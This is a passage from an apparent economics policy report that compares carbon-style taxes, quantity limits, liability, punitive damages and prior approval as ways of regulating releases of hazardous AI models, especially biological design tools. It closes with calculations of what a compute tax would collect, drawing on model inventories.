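In Weitzman's framework, the strongest argument for a quantity limit is a threshold beyond which harm jumps. His example was the point at which pollution makes a river unfit for swimming. People who worry about climate change often have such a threshold in mind. In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) tested how much difference a threshold makes, using a modified version of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, with more than a thousand combinations of uncertain conditions.

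When damage rose with the square of warming, the best carbon tax produced $138 billion of expected net benefits and the best limit on emissions produced $20 billion. Pizer then made damage rise with the twelfth power of warming, so that warming below three degrees does almost nothing and warming above four degrees destroys the economy. As Weitzman's formula suggests, the limit then did better than the tax, by more than $600 billion. But both policies were worth more than $34 trillion, so the choice of instrument changed the gain by about 2%. Across all the versions Pizer ran, limits never improved on taxes by more than 10%, and taxes remained ahead until damage rose with the sixth power of warming.

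Pizer's first explanation is that avoiding a catastrophe is worth so much that any policy strong enough to do it captures most of the gain. The second is that limits lose some of their precision because they apply to emissions, while the threshold is a temperature, and the link between the two is uncertain. To be sure of staying below the threshold, the government has to set a stricter limit than it would usually need, just as it would have to set a higher tax.

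Uncertainty about where the threshold lies further weakens the case for limits. If damage might jump anywhere from two degrees of warming to eight, expected damage rises gradually. Pizer left this uncertainty out of his simulations for that reason. People usually argue the opposite, that a strict limit is needed because nobody knows where the danger begins.

These results are a reason to doubt that the risk of catastrophe is enough to justify choosing limits over taxes. Releasing a model, like emitting carbon, is also only a step towards the harm, and it is unclear how many releases would make an attack likely. But Pizer compared the best possible tax with the best possible limit, both on carbon emissions. The tax that avoided catastrophe began at $35 per tonne of carbon in 2010 and passed $500 by 2060, compared with $8 and $30 when damage was mild. His result supports a high tax on hazardous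 releases, but not a tax on training compute, which hardly affects them.

Newell and Pizer studied harms from an accumulated stock, such as greenhouse gases. When the stock is already large, one year's emissions make little difference, so the benefit curve for that year is flat and a price is better. They also found that if damage rises steeply enough to justify a limit in the near term, it also justifies very large cuts in emissions. In their general analysis, prices are better whenever the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%, unless the existing stock is small or benefits and costs diverge quickly.

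Published models accumulate in a similar way, because nobody can recall the copies. If hundreds of equally capable models are already public, another one adds little risk, and a modest charge or no policy at all would be enough. If no model with a certain dangerous ability is public, the stock is zero and Newell and Pizer's case for prices does not apply. A sensible limit is then probably close to zero releases.

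### Planning for the worst case

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the government judges a policy by its average result. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026) assumes instead that the regulator cares about the worst case. The regulator can choose any schedule of charges, as Kaplow and Shavell proposed. It knows the average harm per unit and how much people want the product, but not which buyers cause the most harm. Under these assumptions, the best schedule for harmful products is a quantity ceiling with no tax below it.

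For example, suppose a hundred laboratories each want to release one model, and the average expected harm is $1 million per model. The government charges $1 million per release, and the thirty laboratories that value their releases most pay it and release their models. In the worst case, all $100 million of expected harm comes from those thirty models, so the charge prevents no harm and stops seventy harmless releases. Any charge that some laboratories would pay has the same worst case. A cautious government should therefore allow all the releases if together they are worth more than $100 million, and otherwise ban them all.

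The conclusion reverses if the government has reason to believe that the laboratories that value their models most tend to have less harmful ones. A flat tax equal to the average harm is then the best policy, even for a cautious government. As in Stavins's analysis, the result depends on whether the most valuable models are also the most dangerous. Kang's case for a ban or a ceiling also depends on judging policies by their worst result, which is a choice about how to treat risk. If the government were willing to assign probabilities to the different patterns of harm, Kaplow and Shavell's analysis would apply again.

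Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion about research. In their model, a developer learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits while deciding whether to continue. The rule with the best guaranteed result puts no extra tax on research up to a hard limit, much like a regulatory sandbox, in which firms can experiment within fixed bounds. Without a hard limit, a developer whose optimism is weak but growing can continue until the result is arbitrarily bad. If the regulator also learns as the work proceeds, the limit should change with the evidence.

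### The first release does most of the harm

A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal objects that AI models differ from car exhaust. A thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times as much harm as one, so a charge per unit of carbon suits exhaust. In the commenter's view, the first company to train a model with a new ability adds a lot of risk, and later companies with similar models add less. The commenter recommends requiring permission from an international body.

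The argument is about the largest general models, but it is stronger for a narrow model that its developer publishes for download. Anyone can copy the file at almost no cost, and the developer can't withdraw it. A second public model with the same ability gives an attacker little that the first didn't, though a later model might be much easier to use or have an ability that earlier ones lacked. So it makes sense to count the first release of each dangerous ability.

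Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous ability. The first release would do $90 million of expected harm and each of the others $1 million, for a total of $99 million. Stopping nine of the ten releases prevents only $9 million of harm, while stopping the tenth prevents the remaining $90 million. The benefit of each further avoided release therefore rises at the end, so B″ is positive. Weitzman's formula would then give a positive Δ, which normally means that a price is better, but this result is misleading here because the formula assumes that the best policy is somewhere in the middle. Allowing five releases would cause almost all of the harm for only half of the benefit, so the government should allow either none of them or all those whose benefits exceed the small extra harm. Weitzman warned in a footnote that without the usual convexity assumptions (here,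 that each further avoided release is worth less than the last), there may be no price that leads to certain outcomes.

Kaplow and Shavell's schedule still works if there is only one developer. It charges $90 million for the first release and $1 million for each one after that. With ten developers, it can fail. If each has one release worth $12 million to it, the ten releases are worth $120 million together, which is more than the $99 million of harm. But no developer would pay $90 million to go first, and each would rather wait for a rival to do it.

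Adjusting the tax rate over time doesn't solve the problem either. If there are no releases at the start, the government sets the rate at $90 million and nobody publishes, but if there are ten, it sets the rate at $1 million and everybody publishes. Either outcome can last indefinitely, even if the other would be better. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote that when harm has this shape, gradual adjustment can settle on a result that isn't the best overall. To choose between the two outcomes, the government has to compare total harm with total benefit, as a licensing authority would.

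A $90 million entry charge has the same effect as a ban on any developer who would gain less than $90 million from publishing a model. That probably includes nearly every university laboratory, since most give their models away. The two policies differ only for developers with more to gain. Kaplow and Shavell would let those developers pay and publish, because the release is worth more than the harm it is expected to do.

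That reasoning holds only if the developer's gain is a good measure of society's gain. A vaccine model might be worth $500 million to patients but very little to the university that built it, and the entry charge would stop its release. The government could offset the charge with a grant, but an official would then have to judge the model's medical value. Conversely, a wealthy group might want to publish a model because of the damage it could do, and its willingness to pay would not be evidence that the release benefits society. A licensing authority can refuse such a group however much it offers, though neither a tax nor a licence will stop a group that publishes in secret.

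The developer also has to pay the entry charge before publication, because it cannot undo the release and may not have $90 million afterwards. Developers would have to notify the government and wait while officials decided whether the model had the dangerous ability and whether any similar model was already public. Publishing without paying would be illegal. The charge would therefore work like a licence, with payment as the condition for approval. Courts have their own ways of distinguishing taxes from prohibitions, but the remaining economic difference is that developers decide whether to publish by comparing the charge with their own gains, while under a licence officials decide by looking at evidence about the model.

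Another disadvantage of the charge is that the government has to set its amount. Suppose experts' estimates of the harm from the first release range from $90 million to $90 billion. Any charge in that range would deter a laboratory that stood to gain $5 million, just as a ban would. A company that stood to gain $1 billion would go ahead with the release if the charge were set at the low estimate, but not if it were set at the high one. The case for a charge over a ban therefore rests on developers with a great deal to gain, and for them the result depends on an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

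## Taxes compared with liability and prior approval: the economic models

Under liability, a government doesn't have to estimate harm in advance, because developers pay only for harm that has happened. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, notes that oil spills, crane accidents and car collisions lead to liability, not taxes, although economists since Pigou have emphasised taxes. He and Kaplow had earlier defended tax schedules against limits, but in this paper he concludes that liability gives better incentives than a tax in most cases.

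### Paying before the harm or after it

In Shavell's model, some people's activities are more dangerous than others'. The expected harm from an oil tanker depends on the strength of its hull and on the fishing and tourism near its route. A tax office can't put all of this into a formula, so Shavell assumes that the tax depends only on the amount of activity, such as the tonnes of oil a tanker carries. Under liability, a court only has to measure the damage from a spill that has already happened. But victims don't always sue, because they may be unable to trace the harm to its source or the damage may be too small to justify a case.

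Write x for the amount of activity, b′(x) for the benefit of one more unit to the person doing it, and y for the expected harm per unit. Let t be the tax per unit and p the probability that victims sue. People expand the activity until one more unit is worth only what it costs them:

- ideal: b′(x) = y
- tax: b′(x) = t
- liability: b′(x) = p × y
- tax and liability together: b′(x) = t + p × y

Everyone pays the same tax, so the best the government can do is set it at the average of y. Liability varies with each person's own y, but it is too low whenever p is less than one.

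In this example with invented numbers, two laboratories publish biological models. For each, b′(x) = 10 − x in millions of dollars, so every further release in a year is worth $1 million less than the last. One laboratory's models sort cell images, and each release does $1 million of expected harm. The other's models design toxins, and each release does $7 million. The best tax equals the average harm, $4 million per release. Victims sue half the time. The table shows average releases per year and the total benefit minus expected harm, in millions of dollars.

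| Policy | Cell-image releases | Toxin releases | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Tax of $4 million | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Liability | 9.5 | 6.5 | 38.75 |
| Liability and a tax of $2 million | 7.5 | 4.5 | 42.75 |
| Ideal | 9 | 3 | 45 |

The tax stops too many cell-image models and too few toxin models. Liability allows too many of both, but it restrains the toxin laboratory much more. Combining the two is the best practical policy. Shavell shows that the government should always impose liability in full and use the tax only to cover harm for which victims don't sue. In the example, liability covers half of the average harm and the $2 million tax covers the other half.

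The ranking depends on how often victims sue and how much expected harm varies among laboratories. In the example, liability does better than the tax only if victims sue more than 40% of the time. If the laboratories' expected harms were $3 million and $5 million, the tax would fall short of the ideal by only $1 million, while liability with half of victims suing would fall short by $4.25 million. Shavell therefore conjectures that taxes suit air pollution, where a tonne does about the same harm whatever its source and victims can rarely prove who emitted it. He thinks liability is better for most other harms.

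He then considers precautions, such as training a tanker's crew or hiring a pilot boat, which the government may be unable to check when it sets the tax. Suppose the toxin laboratory could screen each model for $1 million, which would cut the expected harm from $7 million to $2 million. The tax is $4 million per release whether or not the laboratory screens, so it has no reason to. If the laboratory is instead liable and half of victims sue, screening saves it $2.5 million in expected damages, which is more than the screening costs. The government could lower the tax for laboratories that screen, but officials would have to inspect the screening.

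Narrow high-hazard models pose problems for both taxes and liability. A tax suits them poorly because they vary enormously in danger, and liability does too because victims would struggle to trace an attack to a particular model. If victims in the example sued only 10% of the time, liability alone would produce a net benefit of $24.75 million, against $36 million for the tax and $37.7 million for both. Shavell's rule would still hold, but the tax alone would produce nearly all of the combined benefit.

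### Developers who cannot pay

Shavell left judgment-proof developers out of this model and mentioned the problem only in a footnote. Suppose a small laboratory has $5 million in assets and publishes a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which is $100 million of expected harm. The laboratory can't lose more than $5 million, so its expected liability is $500, even if victims are certain to sue.

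The incentive to take care almost disappears. A $50,000 safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the laboratory only $250. The laboratory also has no financial reason to care whether the worst case would cost $10 million or $1 trillion, because it would lose everything either way. A court might multiply the damages for victims who sue to make up for those who don't, but Shavell notes that the larger award could exceed the defendant's assets.

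A tax is less vulnerable to this problem, as Shavell's footnote explains, because it depends on expected harm, which is much smaller than the actual harm from a rare disaster. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in a million, the laboratory's expected liability is $5. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $1 million, which the laboratory can afford, and it would publish only if the model were worth more than that to it.

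Taxes have this advantage only while the developer can afford them, which for this laboratory and this catastrophe means a probability below five in a million. At one in 10,000, the tax is $100 million, which the laboratory can't pay, and lenders are unlikely to finance a model that it gives away. The tax then acts as a ban, like the $90 million entry charge in the earlier example. The laboratory's lack of assets, which makes liability far too weak, also makes the tax prohibitive.

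### Liability or prior approval

If a tax on a small laboratory would work as a ban anyway, comparing liability with rules that apply before release may be more useful. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

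A small laboratory knows its model's training data and design better than any official, but it may know much less about who might misuse the model or whether another group has already published the missing step in a dangerous method. An agency that examines many models and talks to intelligence services could know more about both. Neither the laboratory nor the agency has past disasters to learn from. Differences in knowledge are therefore a reason to prefer prior approval only if the agency has real expertise, which a new agency might lack for years.

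Inability to pay clearly favours prior approval, since a refusal works just as well on a laboratory with no money. The chance that a laboratory will escape a lawsuit also favours it. An attacker may download the model anonymously, combine it with other tools and act years later, when the laboratory may have closed. Victims would have to find the attacker, identify the model used and show that it made a difference.

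Shavell's companion paper, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, notes that liability saves administrative costs because courts act only when harm occurs, whereas an approval system also examines harmless models. Suppose an agency reviews 200 models a year for $50,000 each, or $10 million in total. Ignoring losses from delaying useful models, the reviews would cover their cost if they stopped one release with $100 million of expected harm every ten years. That is a low threshold if such models exist, but it depends on an estimate of harm that nobody can confirm.

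Shavell (1983) thought the government should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, but he did not treat this as a reason to abandon liability. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better, and using both is generally best because a regulator lacks perfect information and liability doesn't reach everyone. For example, a laboratory that hid a dangerous test result from the agency could still be sued, which gives it some reason to be honest, at least if it has assets to lose.

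### Testing models before release

Economists have since built models specifically for AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who chooses how novel an algorithm will be. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their side effects are more uncertain. The developer can beta test the algorithm on a small group of users and then decide whether to release it to everyone. The developer suffers from side effects only as much as any other household does, so it ignores nearly all of the harm.

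Guerreiro and colleagues find that prior approval alone isn't enough. Suppose the regulator approves every algorithm whose benefits exceed its harm, and a developer can build either of two designs. The familiar one is worth $10 million and does $1 million of harm, while the novel one is worth $13 million and does $6 million of harm. The regulator would approve either, although society gains $9 million from the familiar design and only $7 million from the novel one. The developer collects the full value from users and pays for almost none of the harm, so it builds the novel one.

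Full liability solves this, because the developer would then earn $9 million from the familiar design and $7 million from the novel one. Guerreiro and colleagues then assume that damages can't exceed the developer's revenue. Liability alone now fails, because a developer who releases an algorithm without testing it will never pay the full damages in the worst outcomes. But if the regulator also requires testing, the result comes close to the best possible one. Developers withdraw any algorithm that the test shows would do more harm than it's worth. For the remaining algorithms, damages are smaller than revenue, so the cap has no effect. The remaining loss comes from delaying algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately.

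The crucial assumption is that the test reveals the harm perfectly. This is plausible for a side effect that shows up among ordinary users, but not for a rare attack. If one user in a million would misuse a biological model, a trial with 1,000 users has a 0.1% chance of including such a person, so a trial without misuse would be almost no evidence of safety. Tests in which experts try to extract dangerous help are more promising, but they reveal only the dangers the experts think to look for. If a small chance of catastrophe remains after testing, the laboratory is still judgment-proof for it, and capped liability no longer gives the right incentive.

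In a later version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude instead that mandatory testing and regulatory approval achieve the best outcome without any liability, while taxes and liability both fail. This version adds the assumptions that developers are more optimistic than the regulator about the harm and that the regulator can't observe how optimistic each developer is.

Liability is weaker when a developer thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does, because the developer responds only to the damages it expects to pay. Suppose the regulator thinks a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected harm of $10 million, while the developer thinks the chance is one in 100,000. Even if the developer could pay in full, it would expect to pay only $100,000 and would go ahead with any release worth more than that. Shavell's model avoids this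 problem because each injurer's choices reflect the true danger of its activity.

A tax based on the regulator's estimate doesn't have this weakness, but it may not lead developers to run tests of the right size. Suppose the best trial has 1,000 users, and without regulation a mildly optimistic developer would choose 5,000 and a very optimistic one 20,000. A single tax per user might reduce these to 600 and 2,500. The regulator can't charge the very optimistic developer more, because that developer would pretend to be less optimistic. A limit of 1,000 users works for both, since both want to test on more people than that.

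In the 2026 model, a tax works as well as approval for the final decision to release or withdraw an algorithm. The regulator sets the tax at zero if the algorithm is worth releasing, and otherwise takes all the revenue so that the developer withdraws it. When a release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy is to allow it if the expected benefits exceed the harm and otherwise forbid it. In their model, a tax that takes all the revenue would then have the same effect as a ban. Publishing a biological model for download is irreversible, so their case against taxes is weakest for the releases that matter most in this report.

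They also show that a discontinuous tax can have the same effect as the limit on testing. The tax confiscates the developer's revenue if the number of users differs from the number the regulator wants. This agrees with Kaplow and Shavell's point that a tax schedule can imitate any limit. But the regulator has to choose the right number of users first, and so has to do all the work of an approval system. The confiscation also assumes that the developer sells the model. A university that publishes its model for free has no revenue to lose, so the government would have to threaten its other assets or make publication illegal.

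The two versions reach different conclusions about approval largely because they give the developer different choices. In the 2023 version, the developer decides how novel the algorithm will be, so approval leaves a bad incentive in place before the regulator reviews it. In the 2026 version, the algorithm already exists, and the developer decides only how widely to test and release it. A laboratory deciding whether to train on virus data is closer to the 2023 case, which suggests that approval should begin before training or be combined with liability.

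In Guerreiro and colleagues' 2026 model, approval reaches the best outcome partly because they measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, approval blocks useful models. They acknowledge that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce damages. They recommend testing and approval when disagreement is large and enforcement is weak.

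### Learning, and the order of adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly an economy should adopt a promising technology that might prove disastrous. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, some industries that switched can't switch back. As years pass without one, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage.

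Private firms adopt too fast because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. Acemoglu and Lensman correct this with a tax on each industry. The rate is the expected harm that firms would otherwise ignore:

tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. Yearly damage to society is δQ, where Q is the quality of the new technology, and firms bear γQ. ρ is the interest rate used to discount the future, and g is the new technology's growth rate.

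In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5%, η is one half, ρ is 4% and g can be 2.6%. If the damage that firms ignore equals one year's output in every year after a disaster, the tax is about 36% of output. If the ignored damage is four times as large, the tax is about 143% of output, and no firm would adopt. After twenty years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8% and the higher tax to about 60% of output, a rate at which some firms could adopt.

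A uniform tax, charged at the same rate in every industry, delays adoption but can't change its order. Industries whose firms bear the least damage themselves always adopt first. Suppose a disaster in pathogen design would do damage to society worth five times the industry's output, while its firms would bear damage worth one times output. In advertising, the damage to society would be twice output and the damage to firms 1.5 times output. Pathogen designers will adopt first under any uniform tax, although they should adopt last. A uniform tax can achieve the best outcome only if the industries that would do more damage to society are also the ones whose firms would bear more damage themselves.

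Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox for cases where the government can't set a separate tax for each industry. It bans the new technology in the most dangerous industries until a certain date and lets the others choose whether to use it. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation, and that combining it with a uniform tax is better still.

Like the Tinbergen rule, this counts against a uniform compute tax but not against every tax. In the model, industry-specific taxes achieve the best outcome and the ban is a fallback. The ban requires less information, because officials only have to identify the industries above a threshold, while separate taxes require a figure for each industry. The model also leaves out judgment-proof firms, which would make some of the taxes uncollectable.

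The conclusion that a ban should expire depends on how people learn about the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would arrive at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology, so a decade without one is equally reassuring whether or not anyone used the technology. For pathogen models, if a decade passes without a disaster under a strict ban, that might show only that the ban worked. The government would need other evidence, such as controlled experiments, before it could safely lift the ban. Acemoglu and Lensman mention learning through adoption as a subject for future work, and such learning could justify limited experiments in a few areas.

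### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make liability work for harms too large to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios where nobody could compensate the victims. In the magazine Noema, he imagines an AI system killing a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

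He proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for and that is associated with a catastrophic risk, the court would also charge for the catastrophe that might have happened. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he wants developers to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause. He would combine this with strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence. US law currently requires that proof and limits punitive damages.

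Suppose a model carries $100 million of expected harm from a possible catastrophe, and there is a 1% chance of a near miss that does $2 million of damage. Ordinary liability for the near miss costs the developer $20,000 on average. To add the $100 million to the developer's expected cost, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after a near miss. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay this, and the prospect might change how it builds its models. A laboratory with only $5 million could lose no more than that, so its expected cost would rise only to $50,000.

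Weil's framework also requires liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. In the example, an insurer covering the $10 billion award would have to charge about $100 million, so the small laboratory would face the same unaffordable bill as under a tax on expected harm. Insurance may also be hard to find, since Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

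Punitive damages also lack one advantage that liability has in Shavell's analysis, which is that courts measure harm that has already happened. A court using Weil's formula must instead estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A tax office would need the same estimate, but the court would make it later, about one particular model, and with evidence from the near miss.

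Before the court reaches that question, it has to establish causation. Suppose a man poisons several people with a toxin he found with the help of a published model. The laboratory will argue that he could have found it in a textbook or with another group's model, and that he, not the laboratory, chose to use it. Under strict liability, the plaintiffs don't have to show that the laboratory was careless, but they still have to show that its model contributed. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly argue that the difficulty of linking damage to a specific model or developer weakens liability and strengthens the case for precautions before release.

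A near miss may also never occur. Weil concedes in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. An engineered pandemic could be such a risk, since the first serious misuse of a pathogen model might cause the catastrophe. He adds that liability can't sensibly make a leading laboratory pay for the harm caused when its progress pushes rivals to move faster and take less care.

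Even where warning shots would otherwise happen, developers may prevent them without making a catastrophe less likely. A laboratory could block amateurs' crude requests, which cause most small incidents, and leave an expert's route open. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this danger. He would have the formula put heavy weight on how strongly reductions in the smaller harm correlate with reductions in the catastrophic one. That would improve the incentive, but the court would have to estimate another quantity.

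Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until administrative regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues instead that liability deals directly with the core problem of frontier AI. His case is strongest for the large companies he has in mind. They have assets worth suing for, and many people use their models, so smaller harms might come to light before a disaster. A small laboratory that publishes a pathogen model usually has few users and no assets worth suing for.

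## Counts of biological AI models: does anything taxable track the danger?

A tax on hazardous models could be based on training compute, the amount of training data, or the model's field, such as protein design or virus research. Two inventories now list more than a thousand biological AI models each, and the team behind one of them has scored a few dozen models for danger. The inventories and scores give a first idea of whether a tax on any of these bases would fall more heavily on dangerous models than on harmless ones.

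### Epoch AI's database

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in February 2026, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Staff searched academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. One language model discarded papers that didn't describe the training of a relevant model, and another extracted details from the rest, such as a model's size, training data and safeguards. Researchers checked every reported safeguard by hand and reviewed 72 notable models more closely.

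Training compute has been estimated for only a small subset of biological AI models, and the estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. The largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the compute of the largest general-purpose ones, in line with Heim and Koessler's estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI also think that data matters more than compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

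The compute used by biological AI models is still growing, but more slowly than before. In an earlier dataset of 361 models, 163 of which had compute estimates, Epoch AI found that compute for the largest protein language models (which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text) had grown about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021. For specialised models, such as those that predict a protein's shape, it had grown about 2.2-fold a year since May 2022. Both rates are uncertain, and the rate for specialised models could be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.4.

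In the 2026 database, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models and 1.4% of all the other models. A compute tax would therefore collect most of its money from developers who already take some precautions, and very little from the rest. However, a laboratory may take precautions that its paper doesn't mention, and Epoch AI didn't test whether the reported safeguards work. An earlier count by Villalobos and Atanasov, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, similarly found safeguards for fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, though the most capable models tended to have more of them.

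Universities produce the vast majority of models with published papers, and most don't restrict access. About 58% of the models in the 2026 database have public code for running them, 46% have public training data and 23% have public weights (the trained parameters). Only 3.8% are available solely through the developer's own servers, where the developer could refuse a request.

About one model in five is a fine-tuned version of an older one. The most common starting point is ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta, which other developers have used to build 58 models in the database. Fine-tuning uses far less compute than training from scratch, so a compute tax would charge these developers only for that small amount. ESM-2 has been public since 2022, so a future tax would come too late to cover the compute used to train it.

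Epoch AI's database has little information on models that drug companies build for their own use, and it leaves out papers that Epoch would have had to buy one by one. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from a weekend research event, found that the Epoch data it used lacked ProteinMPNN, an influential protein-design tool. A tax office working from a published list would miss taxpayers for the same reasons.

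### The RAND Europe index

In September 2025, the research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a risk index for AI-enabled biological tools. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design (a viral vector is a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) and the prediction of pathogen properties. They picked 57 of the most advanced tools and assessed what abilities someone could misuse, how mature each tool was and how easy it was to obtain. They then combined these judgements into one score.

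RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* placed 13 of the 57 tools in its top group, Red. Several of these could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were Amber, meaning they deserve a closer look case by case, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 61.5% of the top group, or eight of the 13 tools, are open source.

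That share doesn't show that dangerous tools are more likely to be open. The team counted availability towards the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one.

The 57 tools also aren't a random sample, because the team chose the most advanced ones, where danger is most likely. Applying the 23% Red share to all 1,131 tools would give about 260 dangerous ones, which is probably too high.

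The scores are judgements, and another panel that weighed ability and availability differently might produce a different list. They also rank tools without measuring expected harm. A Red tool might be twice or a thousand times as dangerous as an Amber one, and a tax office would need to know which. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that researchers have built several tests for general-purpose models but still lack basic measurements of what biological models can do.

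Comparing the 57 scores with the compute used to train each tool would directly test whether a compute tax tracks the danger, but outsiders can't do this because the index doesn't name the tools. Manlangit and colleagues think this was deliberate, since a list of the most dangerous tools would also help an attacker. They didn't name tools in their own study either.

The evidence on compute is therefore indirect and mixed. Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and open datasets. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still beat large biological foundation models on specific tasks, and that the large models struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. However, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters, beat smaller models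 on most of its benchmark tasks. More compute does seem to help among models of the same kind, but it is a much weaker guide to which of two different kinds of model is more dangerous. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts the ability and risk of such tools.

### A lower threshold for biology

Governments have tried once to adjust a compute threshold for a model's field. The US executive order of October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, instead of 10²⁶. Developers above it had to report on matters such as cybersecurity and safety tests, but they did not have to pay or ask permission.

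Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from early 2024, identified one model above the lower threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which used about 6 × 10²³ operations. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. But Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap finished training xTrimoPGLM-100B in June 2023, before the order existed, and a US reporting rule would have had little power over them anyway.

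At least two American models followed. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, reported about 10²⁴ operations for the largest version of its protein model ESM3, which it announced in June 2024 while the order was in force. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre, released Evo 2, a DNA model that used about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twenty times the threshold. The threshold no longer applied, because Executive Order 14148 had revoked the 2023 order a month earlier.

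The lower threshold had two weaknesses that a tax with a special rate for biology would share. One is that it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. The language model Galactica used more than 10²³ operations and learned partly from protein and gene databases, but most of its data was other text, so it probably fell outside the rule. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10²⁵ operations could include every known protein sequence in its training data and still not count as biological. A developer could deliberately avoid a special tax rate by adding ordinary text to the training data, although this would take more compute.

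The rule's other weakness is that its lower threshold covered only models trained on biological sequences. It didn't apply to the reversed drug-discovery model that listed candidate poisons, because that model learned from small molecules. Small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's database.

A fixed threshold also catches more models as compute grows. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year, successors to a specialised model that uses a tenth of the threshold today would exceed it in about three years. Those successors would not necessarily be more dangerous.

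### What a 10% compute tax would collect

Suppose a government taxes training compute at 10% of its cost, and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations. The table shows the resulting tax bills, and what they would be if a dollar bought only a tenth as many operations.

| Training run | Operations | Tax at 10¹⁸ per dollar | Tax at 10¹⁷ per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| General threshold in the 2023 order | 10²⁶ | $10 million | $100 million |
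| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | $225,000 | $2.25 million |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10²³ | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Biological threshold in the 2023 order | 10²³ | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Smallest runs in Epoch AI's database | 10¹⁷ | 1 cent | 10 cents |

The price of 10¹⁸ operations per dollar is close to the one Heim and Koessler used, which they called optimistic. It assumes that the chips run at nearly full speed, which they don't in practice. Epoch AI puts the cost of a run of 10²⁴ operations in the "high millions of dollars", several times the $1 million in the first calculation.

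The record of xTrimoPGLM-100B supports the same conclusion. Its developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from January 18 to June 30, 2023. At full speed, those chips would have done about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, but the run took only 6 × 10²³, about 18% of that. If the chips worked only on this model throughout and each rented for $1.13 an hour, the rate implied by 10¹⁸ operations per dollar at full speed, the developers got about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. The right-hand column is probably more accurate for biological models.

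The ratios between models are the same in every column. Compared with the tax on a run at the general threshold, the tax on Evo 2 is about 1/44 as large, and the tax on a model at the biological threshold is 1/1,000 as large. Most of the models in the database are much smaller than Evo 2. The tax on a model that needs 10²⁰ operations would be between $10 and $100, which is less than the laboratory would spend on filling in the tax form.

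### How to grade a stand-in for harm

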